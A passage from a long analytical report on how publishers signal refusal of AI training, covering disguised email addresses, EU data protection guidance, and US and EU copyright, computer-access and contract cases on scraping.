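With the homepage attached, the chatbots gave the right address in 75% to 89% of queries and almost never refused. Claude refused nine times out of ten when it had only a name, but about once in a hundred when it had the page. ChatGPT did best with the page. The abstract ranks Gemini first, with 74% correct (the paper's tables give 79.8%), but that ranking combines queries with and without the page, so a chatbot that rarely refuses ranks higher.

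The chatbots also failed in different ways. Among the 53 professors whose addresses produced disagreements, Amsalem and Berger found that misread "at" and "dot" spellings accounted for over 40% of Gemini's errors, but around 10% of ChatGPT's and 7% of Claude's. ChatGPT and Claude more often had trouble with the page's code or with addresses shown as pictures.

These results are weaker evidence about disguises than the paper's conclusion suggests. Amsalem and Berger don't report how many of the 100 homepages disguised the address, so nobody can calculate a success rate for disguised addresses alone. The queries with only a name also don't show that the models had learned anything from homepages. Prominent professors print their addresses on their papers, Gemini could have guessed some addresses from a university's usual format, and the researchers couldn't see whether the chatbots were looking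 things up.

Huang and colleagues have since used newer models on far more pages. They first ran fixed rules, which recovered the addresses of 13,331 scholars. On pages where the rules found no clear answer, they used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GLM-5.3, which recovered another 2,593. An agent that could follow links found 1,788 more. When two independent annotators checked a sample, the full set of addresses matched on 132 of 143 pages.

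Writing "[at]" in an email address now gives little protection against a language model that visits the page. But people may keep using this old precaution because they still object to what it was meant to prevent.

### The narrow and broad readings

The teacher's disguise refuses harvesting of her address. A developer still has to decide whether it also bears on the rest of the page.

On a narrow reading of the disguise, a developer should remove or mask the address but may treat the rest of the page like any other. On a broad reading, the disguise is a reason to leave the whole page out of the training data.

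The purpose of these tools supports the narrow reading. Cloudflare and Drupal both describe their tools as protection against people who collect addresses for spam, and neither hides the surrounding text. The teacher presumably wants readers to write to her, or she would have left the address out.

*Beyond "[at]"* itself disguises the corresponding author's email address, with "(at)" in place of the @ symbol. It would be strange to conclude from this that he objects to anyone analysing a research paper he has made public.

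Huang and colleagues also came close to the narrow reading in how they handled other people's pages. They treated robots.txt as an objection to crawling and excluded homepages it disallowed, but they collected disguised addresses from pages it allowed. They refused to release the addresses because doing so would expose scholars' data "beyond the context in which they chose to publish it".

The best case for the broad reading is that the teacher had no obvious way to refuse AI training when she wrote the line. She has shown that she dislikes one kind of automated collection, and people who dislike one kind may well dislike another. A developer could also adopt the broad reading on the general moral principle that being unsure of someone's wishes is a reason to leave their work alone.

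Disguised addresses would be a poor way to identify people who object to AI training. Many pages would be excluded because a default setting disguised their addresses, while people who object strongly but publish no address would get no protection. Disguises may even be rarer on sites that try to keep bots out. On pages that first required Huang and colleagues' software to show that it was a real browser, 76.1% of addresses were plain, compared with 51.4% on pages with no visible barrier. A few institutions account for many of those challenges, so their templates may explain part of the difference. Even so, the figures do not support the idea that a disguised address indicates a site that tries to keep crawlers out.

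Even under the narrow reading, developers would need more than a basic filter, because they would have to look for the common substitutions as well as the @ sign. The teacher's name would remain beside the masked address.

### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including their names and contact details. It still covers an address written with "[at]" instead of "@", because any reader can connect the address to its owner. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national regulators apply the GDPR consistently, has issued two pieces of guidance on AI training, an opinion in December 2024 and draft guidelines in July 2026.

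The GDPR requires a legal basis for collecting personal data. The EDPB says in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that consent will rarely be that basis, since a developer who scrapes the web usually can't ask everyone. Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interests instead. They must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't override it.

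That last step is a balancing test that depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. Signals on a page therefore matter even where nobody has formally consented or refused. In its opinion, the EDPB (2024) told regulators to consider whether the data were public, where the data came from, what privacy settings the site offered and whether people knew their data were online.

Regulators treat robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to let people through and keep programs out) as evidence of what people reasonably expect, and their guidance has become firmer. In 2024 the EDPB said one possible safeguard was to skip websites, or sections of them, that "clearly object" to scraping. The CNIL went further in June 2025, requiring developers to exclude sites that object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, according to Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system*. Under the same guidance,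 processing does not meet people's reasonable expectations if developers ignore a site's restrictions, including those in its terms of use. The CNIL doesn't ban scraping outright, and it calls for case-by-case analysis in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026).

The EDPB's 2026 draft is similar to the French guidance. Under the draft, developers "should" exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures such as robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA. The draft places this under data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs. If people know a site has such measures, they are also less likely to expect anyone to scrape it.

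Neither the draft nor the French lists in the law firm's summary mention disguised addresses. Such addresses would fit the EDPB's wording badly, because its examples are measures that "aim to prohibit access to pages by robots", and the brackets in the teacher's address don't stop robots from accessing the page. The draft also refers to measures that people know about, so an encoding that Cloudflare added without the teacher's knowledge would be weak evidence of what she expected.

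The guidance leans towards allowing collection of the essay. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB says people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it, and it gives an article on an open blog as an example of more public material. Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* describes a matching French criterion, under which a site's lack of restrictions counts towards an expectation of reuse, and the teacher's site has no restrictions. But the EDPB says that a missing robots.txt file is not consent, and that people can't always expect reuse for every purpose.

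The law supports the narrow reading for the address, whatever the brackets mean. The 2026 draft tells developers to use regular expressions to filter out personal data with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers. The EDPB's opinion suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, especially when training language models, because the actual details often don't matter. This reasoning also applies to plain addresses. The disguise adds some evidence that the teacher doesn't expect automated collection of that line, and it would be odd for a developer to mask plain addresses but not disguised ones.

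The one route to the broad result doesn't depend on the disguise. In an example about informing people whose data a developer has collected, the EDPB lists excluding pages where people are directly identifiable as an appropriate measure. A developer who followed that example would leave out the teacher's page because her name is on it, whether or not she had disguised her address.

### Whose expectations a site can show

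In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Hinfey (2026) objects that the EDPB gives these technical measures too much weight. She is the chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells scraping tools, so she has an interest in the outcome. She mainly argues that platforms control robots.txt and CAPTCHAs, while the people whose data appear on a platform usually don't. A large platform could shut out its competitors by editing a text file and continue training its own models on the same posts.

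She is right about who controls the file, and Lawenda's finding that vendors' defaults produce many opt-outs supports her. Her further argument, that if the absence of robots.txt isn't consent then its presence can't be a prohibition, is weaker. A missing file may only mean that nobody thought about the question, but somebody had to write a rule against crawlers. That rule is some evidence of what people on the site can expect, even if the platform wrote it for its own reasons. Her point about control also matters much less for a personal homepage like the teacher's, where the person who controls the server is the person the page describes.

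Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU proposals still under consideration in July 2026, would amend the GDPR to create an explicit legal basis for the leftover processing of specially protected data, such as health information, if developers had robust safeguards. That provision wouldn't affect an ordinary email address.

### The right to object

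When a developer relies on legitimate interests, the GDPR also lets people object to that developer's use of their data on grounds relating to their own situation. The developer must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. A disguised address almost certainly isn't such an objection, because it isn't directed at any developer and gives no grounds.

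The formal signals don't fill the gap because, as Darous points out, they weren't designed for this right. They cover pages or types of content, and a method for each person to object individually "reste à construire" (has yet to be built). The former pupil in the teacher's essay would need such a method.

The EDPB suggests that developers keep opt-out lists where people can identify themselves and object before their data are collected. It also suggests letting people object without giving a reason, and leaving some time between collecting data and training on them so that people can object.

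An opt-out list only helps people who know the developer exists, and the developer still has to find their data. If the teacher gave a company her email address so that it could remove her details, a search for the usual spelling would miss her homepage, where the address is disguised.

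## Paywalls, logins and notices in United States law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR's right to object. A publisher who wants an American court to enforce a refusal of AI training has to use laws that Congress and the courts developed for other problems, such as DVD piracy, hacking and broken contracts. The outcome depends largely on whether the publisher blocked the crawler or only asked it to stay away.

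### What each barrier stops

Suppose the teacher starts charging for her essays and sets up a hard paywall. Her server then sends the full text only to subscribers who have signed in. A crawler without an account gets a headline and perhaps an opening paragraph.

A metered paywall allows each visitor a few free articles a month. The site usually keeps count with a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, so a crawler that discards cookies looks like a new visitor every time and never reaches the limit. Some sites send the whole article to everyone and use a script to cover it with a request for payment. A crawler that doesn't run scripts collects the article without loading the request.

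| Barrier | What it stops | What it suggests about the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Hard paywall | Anyone without a paid account | Objects to unpaid reading |
| Metered paywall | Visitors the site recognises as having used up their free articles | Welcomes casual readers but wants regular ones to pay |
| Login | Anyone without an account, even a free one | Wants to know who is reading, and usually wants them to accept terms |
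| CAPTCHA | Programs that can't pass the test | Objects to automated visits, whatever they are for |
| Network-level blocking | Requests from certain addresses, or too many at once | Objects to those visitors, or to the load on the server |

A publisher can put up any of these measures without having thought about AI training. Some publishers with paywalls will let AI companies use their archives for a fee. News Corp, which charges people to read the *Wall Street Journal*, licensed its newspapers' content to OpenAI in 2024. A developer that buys one subscription and copies the whole archive has met the condition of access, although the publisher set that price for a single reader. Most publishers would object, but they would have to rely on the subscription terms, because the paywall only required payment.

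A CAPTCHA comes closer than a paywall or login to an objection to machines, but a site owner might have installed it to stop comment spam, and it would shut out a university's web archive as well as an AI company. Network-level blocking can be more specific. A block on a list of known AI crawlers is a fairly clear message about AI, while a limit on requests per minute shows only that the owner wants crawlers to slow down.

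### Breaking a digital lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, prohibits people from getting around technical protections on copyrighted works. A casebook chapter from Duke Law divides these protections into access controls, which keep people from reaching a work, and rights controls, which keep them from copying or distributing it and which courts often call copy controls. Congress banned both circumventing access controls and supplying tools to do so. For copy controls, it banned only supplying the tools. A developer therefore doesn't violate section 1201 by defeating a copy control, although the copying may still infringe copyright.

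A measure counts as an access control if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing the measure means decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without that authority.

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, argued that robots.txt met this definition. It alleged that OpenAI's GPTBot had scraped its sites despite rules telling it not to. Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. In the extracts Sookman reproduces, Stein compares robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. A crawler needs no information or process to reach the page, because it can ignore the request. He added that ignoring a request isn't circumvention anyway. According to law.co.il's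 *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright*, he thought circumvention had to resemble breaking and entering.

Ziff Davis then proposed an amended complaint. It alleged that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawler to ignore the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. If so, OpenAI would have switched off something that had kept it out, which sounds more like disabling a lock. Stein rejected the proposed complaint three days after the first ruling. He reasoned that even on Ziff Davis's account, robots.txt affects a crawler only if its developer has chosen to obey it. His reading fits the statutory definition well, but it means that a developer's bad faith makes no difference under this section.

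The same reasoning would cover a "noai" tag, a sentence in the terms of service or the new policy token, since a crawler can ignore all three and still reach the page. The teacher's disguised address is slightly different, because a program has to convert "[at]" into "@" before it can use the address. But an email address is a fact and almost certainly too short for copyright to protect, while the essay, which is protected, can be read without any decoding.

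### Pages that are open to people and closed to programs

Courts have had more trouble with measures meant to let people in for free but keep programs out. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) counts more than twenty lawsuits by May 2026 over automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data.

In one lawsuit, record companies accuse Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of training on recordings it took from YouTube. YouTube gives each video's page a public address but hides the media file's address by scrambling it with a changing code called a rolling cipher. Suno used free software to download the files. It argued that anyone can stream the songs for free, so the cipher must be a copy control, and the DMCA doesn't forbid getting around copy controls.

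Judge Dennis Saylor allowed the record companies to add the claim on 18 August 2026. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026), he draws three principles from earlier cases, and they also help with paywalls:

- A measure can control access even though people may use the authorised route for free. DVD encryption would still be an access control if film studios gave away a player with every disc.
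- A measure doesn't control access if another route is wide open, just as a lock on the back door doesn't secure a house with an unlocked front door. A paywall that sends the full article to everyone and covers it with a script is vulnerable on this point.
- Someone who goes through the authorised process without permission hasn't circumvented it. A company that reads a site with a password issued to somebody else may have broken other laws, but not this one.

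Saylor assumed for now that the record companies' allegations were true, and he did not decide how Suno's tools worked. Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York reached a similar result in April 2026, when he refused to dismiss Sony's claim against Udio, another music generator (Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026)). Other judges may be less receptive. At a July hearing in California, the judge pressed video creators on whether their complaint about YouTube's security measures was really about copyright (Miller's *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute* (2026)).

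In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a California court accepted a CAPTCHA as an access control because the visitor had to supply information that programs couldn't. Chambers asks whether courts will still call CAPTCHAs effective now that programs can solve many of them. Saylor's third principle raises another difficulty, because a program that types in the right answer has arguably gone through the authorised process without permission, like someone using a borrowed password. Courts disagree about this, as Google's suit against SerpApi shows.

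### Google, Reddit and the scraped search results

SerpApi sells the results of automated Google searches. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends a small test to the browser behind an unfamiliar query. An ordinary browser passes it without the user noticing. Google says SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones and shares each solved test with machines that never took it.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that she distinguished between two kinds of results page. Many pages contain no copyrighted content, so SearchGuard isn't protecting a copyrighted work there, and Google can't bring that part of the suit again. Other pages include copyrighted images that Google licenses, but Google hadn't shown that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard.

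Google filed an amended complaint about the licensed material, but the judge dismissed that too on 9 November and gave Google until 30 November to try once more. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she hasn't ruled that the scraping is lawful. She also accepted several of Google's arguments. According to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), one was that disguised browsers, rotating network addresses and solving CAPTCHAs all count as circumvention.

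Reddit has done better against SerpApi, which it sued along with Perplexity, an AI search company, for taking Reddit posts from Google's results to use in Perplexity's answers. This use is grounding, but the same law would apply to collecting posts for training. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

On 31 July 2026 a New York court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims go ahead. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents. The court also found that some of the Reddit excerpts in search results were probably long and creative enough for copyright protection.

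The two courts differ most over permission from copyright owners. Reddit's users own most of what they post, and the New York court thought it plausible that they had authorised SearchGuard indirectly, through their agreement with Reddit and Reddit's agreement with Google. In the court's view, owners don't need to approve each protective measure if they have authorised such measures in general. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies with detailed licensing contracts are in a stronger position. But according to Novaknown, when Google relied on its Reddit licence in California, Gonzalez Rogers found that the licence didn't show the owners' authority. The complaints were different and neither court binds the other, so an appeal court will probably have to settle the question.

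The teacher would have an easier case than either company. She wrote the essay and runs the site, so if she put a CAPTCHA in front of the essay, the copyright owner would clearly have authorised the measure. If a blogging platform added the CAPTCHA, the platform might have to show that she had agreed to it.

The New York court dismissed Reddit's claim that SearchGuard is also a copy control, because SearchGuard has no effect on what visitors do with a page once they have it. An access barrier alone doesn't show whether training, or any other later use, is acceptable.

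### Computer access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Publishers have argued that a crawler lacks authorisation once they tell it to stop.

The leading case against that view is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. In 2017 LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop, and tried to block its software. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of a newer ruling on the CFAA. The judges thought authorisation matters only where a computer's owner generally requires permission, for example through a password. Anyone could view the profiles, so LinkedIn probably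 couldn't turn hiQ's visits into hacking by objecting to them.

On this reasoning, the teacher couldn't use the CFAA to protect an open page, even if she wrote to every AI company to object. Her position would be different if the page required a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court ruled against a company that kept entering Facebook accounts, with the users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop.

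A recent case about AI agents has complicated the rule for logins. Perplexity's Comet browser can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the browser as a human user, and in March 2026 a judge relied on *Power Ventures* to grant Amazon a preliminary injunction (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge considered Amazon's permission necessary even if the customer had agreed.

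The Ninth Circuit set aside the injunction on 4 August. It concluded that it is the customer who accesses Amazon, with help from Perplexity's tool (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). This probably doesn't help a company that collects training data from behind a login, because the company runs its crawler for its own purposes rather than a customer's, and would struggle to argue that a user accessed the site.

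### Terms that a crawler never reads

hiQ won on computer access but lost on contract. Later in 2022 the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the parties settled.

A contract needs agreement from both sides. Someone who creates an account usually ticks a box to accept the terms, so a login gives the publisher good evidence of agreement. Lawyers call terms that are only linked at the bottom of a page "browsewrap", and courts are often unwilling to enforce them against visitors who may never have seen them. A crawler doesn't tick a box to accept terms, and its developer may never have looked at the site.

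Reddit is testing how far terms like these can bind an AI company. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass and unfair competition. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* suggests that Reddit may do better than most, because a sophisticated company that knew about the terms can't easily plead ignorance. Reddit also offers an official interface to its data, and a court might see choosing to scrape instead as a knowing breach. The teacher has no such interface, and would first have to prove that someone at the company knew about her terms.

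The wording of the terms can also decide the case. Bright Data sells scraped web data, and Meta sued it for collecting public material from Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data. He read Meta's terms as covering people's use of their accounts, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had been logged in when it scraped. Bright Data had accounts on both services, but the terms still didn't apply to what it collected while logged out.

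Judge William Alsup dismissed X's suit against the same company in May 2024, on different grounds. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright claims under another name. X's users own their posts and give X a licence to display them. Alsup reasoned that if X could forbid everyone else from copying public posts, it would have its own private copyright system, in which it could block copying that its users welcomed or that copyright law allowed. X's claims about access to its servers failed separately, because X hadn't adequately alleged harm to the servers.

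Copyright preemption has defeated several similar claims. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit used it to dismiss unjust enrichment, unfair competition and implied contract claims over the way Google displayed a business's website (Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Website Framing Claim as Preempted by Copyright* (2024)). It also held that a copy of a website isn't the sort of property someone can trespass on. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim as preempted, and Reddit lost two state-law claims against SerpApi on the same ground.

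Most of those claims didn't involve an express promise, so the law on written terms that both sides accepted is less settled. Alsup's main worry also doesn't apply to the teacher, because she owns what she publishes. If she wrote "no AI training" into her terms and could prove that a developer had agreed to them, she would have a better claim than X did. Without proof of agreement, she could rely only on copyright.

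### When silence counts as permission

Copying an essay without permission can infringe copyright, but permission doesn't have to be in writing. A court may infer permission from what the owner did, which is called an implied licence. The best-known example on the web is *Field v. Google*, which a federal court in Nevada decided in 2006.

Google's search results used to include "Cached" links to stored copies of pages. Blake Field, a lawyer and writer, put his work on a website whose robots.txt file allowed all crawlers, then sued Google for showing the cached copies. He knew that Google would make them and that a "noarchive" tag would prevent it, but he deliberately left out the tag, hoping to bring a lawsuit. The court held that his decision gave Google an implied licence.

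An AI developer might argue that a publisher who could have blocked its crawler but didn't has made the same decision as Field. That argument depends on what the publisher knew, and most publishers know much less than Field did. Many artists have never heard of robots.txt. Many pages in the training archives date from before AI companies offered any opt-out. OpenAI explained how to block GPTBot only in August 2023, years after the teacher wrote her contact line.

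The opt-outs for AI training are also worse than the one Field had. He could have stopped Google from showing his cached pages with one tag, even after Google had copied them. Refusing training has meant naming dozens of crawlers, and a refusal comes too late once the model is trained. Search engines send site owners visitors in return for copying, so it is reasonable to assume that most owners welcome the copying, but an AI developer can't assume the same about training.

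Another court refused to extend *Field* to a news service in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). Meltwater crawled news sites and sent excerpts to paying customers. It argued that publishers who hadn't used robots.txt against it had given it an implied licence. The New York judge rejected that argument because it would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying. She also saw no sign that the two sides had reached any understanding about how much Meltwater could take.

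Developers will have a better argument once the policy token is in wide use. A professional publisher who knows about the token in 2028 and blocks several other crawlers, but leaves the token out, would be in a position closer to Field's. Even then, the publisher could point out that a missing token expresses no preference under Kelley's draft.

Informal signals are more useful against a claim of implied licence than under section 1201. Any evidence of unwillingness makes such a licence harder to infer, and Frankfurt Kurnit makes the same point about robots.txt. A judge can read a footer notice even if no crawler would understand it. The teacher's disguised address would add very little, since it concerns only the email she receives.

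### Fair use and refusal

An AI developer doesn't need an implied licence if its copying is fair use. American courts decide this by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. Fair use isn't infringement, even if the copyright owner has refused permission. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked to record a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the publisher refused. In 1994, the Supreme Court said that this refusal didn't count against the group's claim of fair use.

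If training on the teacher's essay is fair use, copyright law gives her no remedy, even if she used a robots.txt rule, a "noai" tag or a disguised address, or wrote to the developer to forbid it. Otherwise, the developer needs permission whether or not she objected. Her refusal affects the result mainly when the developer relies on an implied licence.

Two California judges ruled on the training of language models in June 2025, and both cases involved pirated books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on books and scanning printed copies Anthropic had bought were both fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to build a permanent general-purpose library. Alsup treated the library as a separate use and held that it wasn't fair. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

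In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria gave more weight to what the copies were for. Meta had downloaded books from pirate collections, but he didn't think this automatically ruled out fair use, because Meta's ultimate purpose was training. He ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors presented too little evidence of market harm. According to law professor Contreras (2026), Chhabria's view is that training is usually not fair use. The ruling left open whether Meta had unlawfully shared the authors' books with others while downloading them (JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library*).

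Neither judge had to rule on a web page whose publisher had objected. When a crawler ignores robots.txt, the publisher's own server still sends it the page, so the copy doesn't come from a pirate. Getting past a hard paywall is closer to what troubled Alsup, because the developer takes something the publisher was selling. The US Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 report on AI training, saying that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use but not decide the question.

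No appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training by 30 July 2026, when Contreras compiled his table of cases. *Bartz* had settled, and there was no early appeal of the fair use ruling in *Kadrey*. The case furthest along was *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a Delaware judge had found in 2025 that Ross's use of Thomson Reuters' legal material to build an AI research tool wasn't fair. An appeals court in Philadelphia heard arguments on 11 June, where Ross conceded that, "at some level", its product and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw are the same to a user (Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*). This similarity may make the case a poor guide to general-purpose chatbots. In the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI, the last written arguments on fair use weren't due until 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment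 briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

Fair use may not protect a developer who circumvented an access control to get its copies. Appeals courts disagree about whether section 1201 applies only when the circumvention is connected to copyright infringement. If that connection is required, a developer whose training is fair use could also escape liability for the circumvention. The New York court in Reddit's case didn't choose between the two views, because it thought Reddit had alleged a sufficient connection. If no connection is required, a working CAPTCHA or paywall could give the teacher a claim that a notice could not. Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a developer who got past barriers on thousands of pages could owe a large sum even if the training was lawful.

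## European copyright law and the machine-readable refusal

A refusal can have more legal force in the European Union than in the United States. If an American court decides that training is fair use, the teacher's objection makes no difference. Under EU law, a commercial developer may copy her essay for training without asking unless she has objected in a suitable form. European courts have disagreed about which forms are suitable.

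### Articles 3 and 4

The law blog IPKat quotes the settled rule in EU copyright law that any exploitation of a protected work "requires the prior consent of the holder of the right in question". The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market makes exceptions to that rule for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends.

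Article 4 of the Directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for TDM on two conditions. The developer must have lawful access to the work. Under the Directive's recitals (its explanatory preamble), this includes access to anything freely available online. The rightsholder must also not have "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for works publicly available online. The developer may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

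Recital 18 says that the only appropriate way to reserve rights in content that is publicly available online is by machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions. Most of the litigation comes from website terms, because they are in ordinary prose. For works that aren't online, such as printed books, the recital allows a contract or a simple declaration.

An objection must be made "expressly", so the teacher's disguised email address doesn't count as one, because it doesn't mention her essay or any kind of analysis. If her site has no other objection, a developer may use the essay under Article 4. The exception makes her consent unnecessary until she objects, so the developer's right to use the essay doesn't mean that she has consented.

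Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, when they mine works for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out of this exception, and Article 7 makes any contract term that contradicts it unenforceable. Even if the teacher put a perfect opt-out on her site, a university could still mine the essay for research, but it would need lawful access, so a paywall would still matter. The Directive also tries to stop companies from using the exception indirectly, by excluding organisations that a company controls if that company gets preferential access to the results.

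The Directive predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and some rightsholders argue that legislators never meant the exception to cover generative AI. Courts have mostly disagreed. By December 2025, EU courts had consistently treated AI training on protected works as a form of TDM, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. In November 2025, however, a Munich court held that the exception doesn't cover song lyrics that a model has memorised and can reproduce, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. On that reasoning, the teacher might have a claim if a model memorised her essay, even though she never opted out.

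### What the publishers wrote

National courts have considered the form of a reservation in three disputes.

| Court and date | What the publisher had written | Did it count as a reservation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Terms of use forbidding automated programs | Probably, though the court didn't need to decide |
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | robots.txt rules against a few named AI crawlers | No |
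| Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court, October 2025 | A data and privacy policy forbidding scraping and data mining | Yes |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | The same terms as in the first Hamburg ruling | No, given the technology of 2021 |
| Danish Eastern High Court, May 2026 | The same policy as in the first Danish ruling | No |

In the Dutch case *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, news publishers had blocked several AI crawlers by name, but not the software used by HowardsHome, a media monitoring company. According to Wolters Kluwer's summary of the ruling, the law doesn't prescribe one technical standard, but automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. The teacher's rule against GPTBot clearly reserves her rights against OpenAI, but a Dutch court might well find that it doesn't reserve them against a company whose crawler she hasn't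 named.

The Hamburg case began when the photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in LAION-5B, a free dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. LAION, the non-profit association that built the dataset, had downloaded a watermarked preview of the picture from a stock photo agency in 2021 and used an existing AI model to check whether the picture matched its description. Kneschke sued over that copy. The courts therefore ruled on how LAION built the dataset, and no court has decided whether anyone could lawfully train a model on his picture.

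The agency's terms prohibited the use of "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access its site for any purpose. The Regional Court ruled for LAION as a research organisation under Article 3, which made the reservation irrelevant. But it added that Article 4 probably wouldn't have helped LAION, because language models can understand a prohibition written like the agency's. The court thought it inconsistent to let developers build ever better text-reading systems under the exception and then excuse them from using those systems to read a refusal.

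The Higher Regional Court agreed that Article 3 protected LAION, but held that Article 4 did too. It held that software must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to exclude the content automatically. It took this mainly from the explanatory memorandum to the German law implementing the Directive, which says that mining should be able to run automatically on online content. The agency's terms also didn't mention TDM, so a program would have had to work out whether a ban on bots covered it.

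The court judged this by what software could do in the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copy. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. González Otero reports in *AI and copyright* that the case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling is not final, even for the technology of 2021.

Kneschke would have lost under Article 3 even if the agency had used a flawless robots.txt file. But a company that later followed LAION's link and downloaded the picture to train a commercial product would be making its own copy. It would have to rely on Article 4, and a court following the Hamburg approach would judge whether the refusal was machine-readable by what software could read on the day of that download.

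### The Danish rental listings

BoligPortal runs what it describes as Denmark's largest rental housing site. ReData sells property data to professional clients, and for several years it collected details such as rent, location and number of rooms from BoligPortal's listings. When BoligPortal became suspicious, it posted 12 advertisements with invented details and soon found those details on ReData's platform. The dispute concerned BoligPortal's rights in its database, not AI training, but the exception and the reservation work the same way for both.

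A link at the bottom of BoligPortal's front page led to a policy that forbade crawling, scraping and data mining, but the site's robots.txt file allowed all bots. ReData argued that the policy didn't count as a refusal and that BoligPortal should have used robots.txt. BoligPortal replied that it had deliberately left the file open so that search engines could index the site, and that it couldn't have blocked ReData's bot without knowing its name (BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*).

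The second part of that reply isn't quite right. BoligPortal could have barred every crawler except the search engines it knew, though at some risk to a site that depends on visitors. BoligPortal's lawyers had written a much more precise objection than the stock photo agency's, explicitly naming data mining.

According to the case summary *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court)*, the court accepted the policy because it was part of the site's HTML, the code in which web pages are written, so both people and automated systems could read it. The court granted a preliminary injunction ordering ReData to stop scraping the site and to stop using what it had collected.

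The Eastern High Court lifted the injunction on 12 May 2026. It distinguished between text that a machine can capture and text that it can interpret. Under *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, a reservation counts only if "the automated processes typically used in scraping" recognise it and therefore leave the content alone. ReData's software could download the policy as easily as the listings, but nothing in the policy would have made it stop. BoligPortal's further appeal is pending.

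The appeal court has the better reading of "machine-readable". Almost every web page is written in HTML, so under the first court's reasoning nearly any sentence on a site would qualify. The Directive's requirement would then exclude only oddities such as a notice inside a photograph. A company copying millions of pages can't have a lawyer read each site's policy, and the requirement makes sense as a way to spare it from having to.

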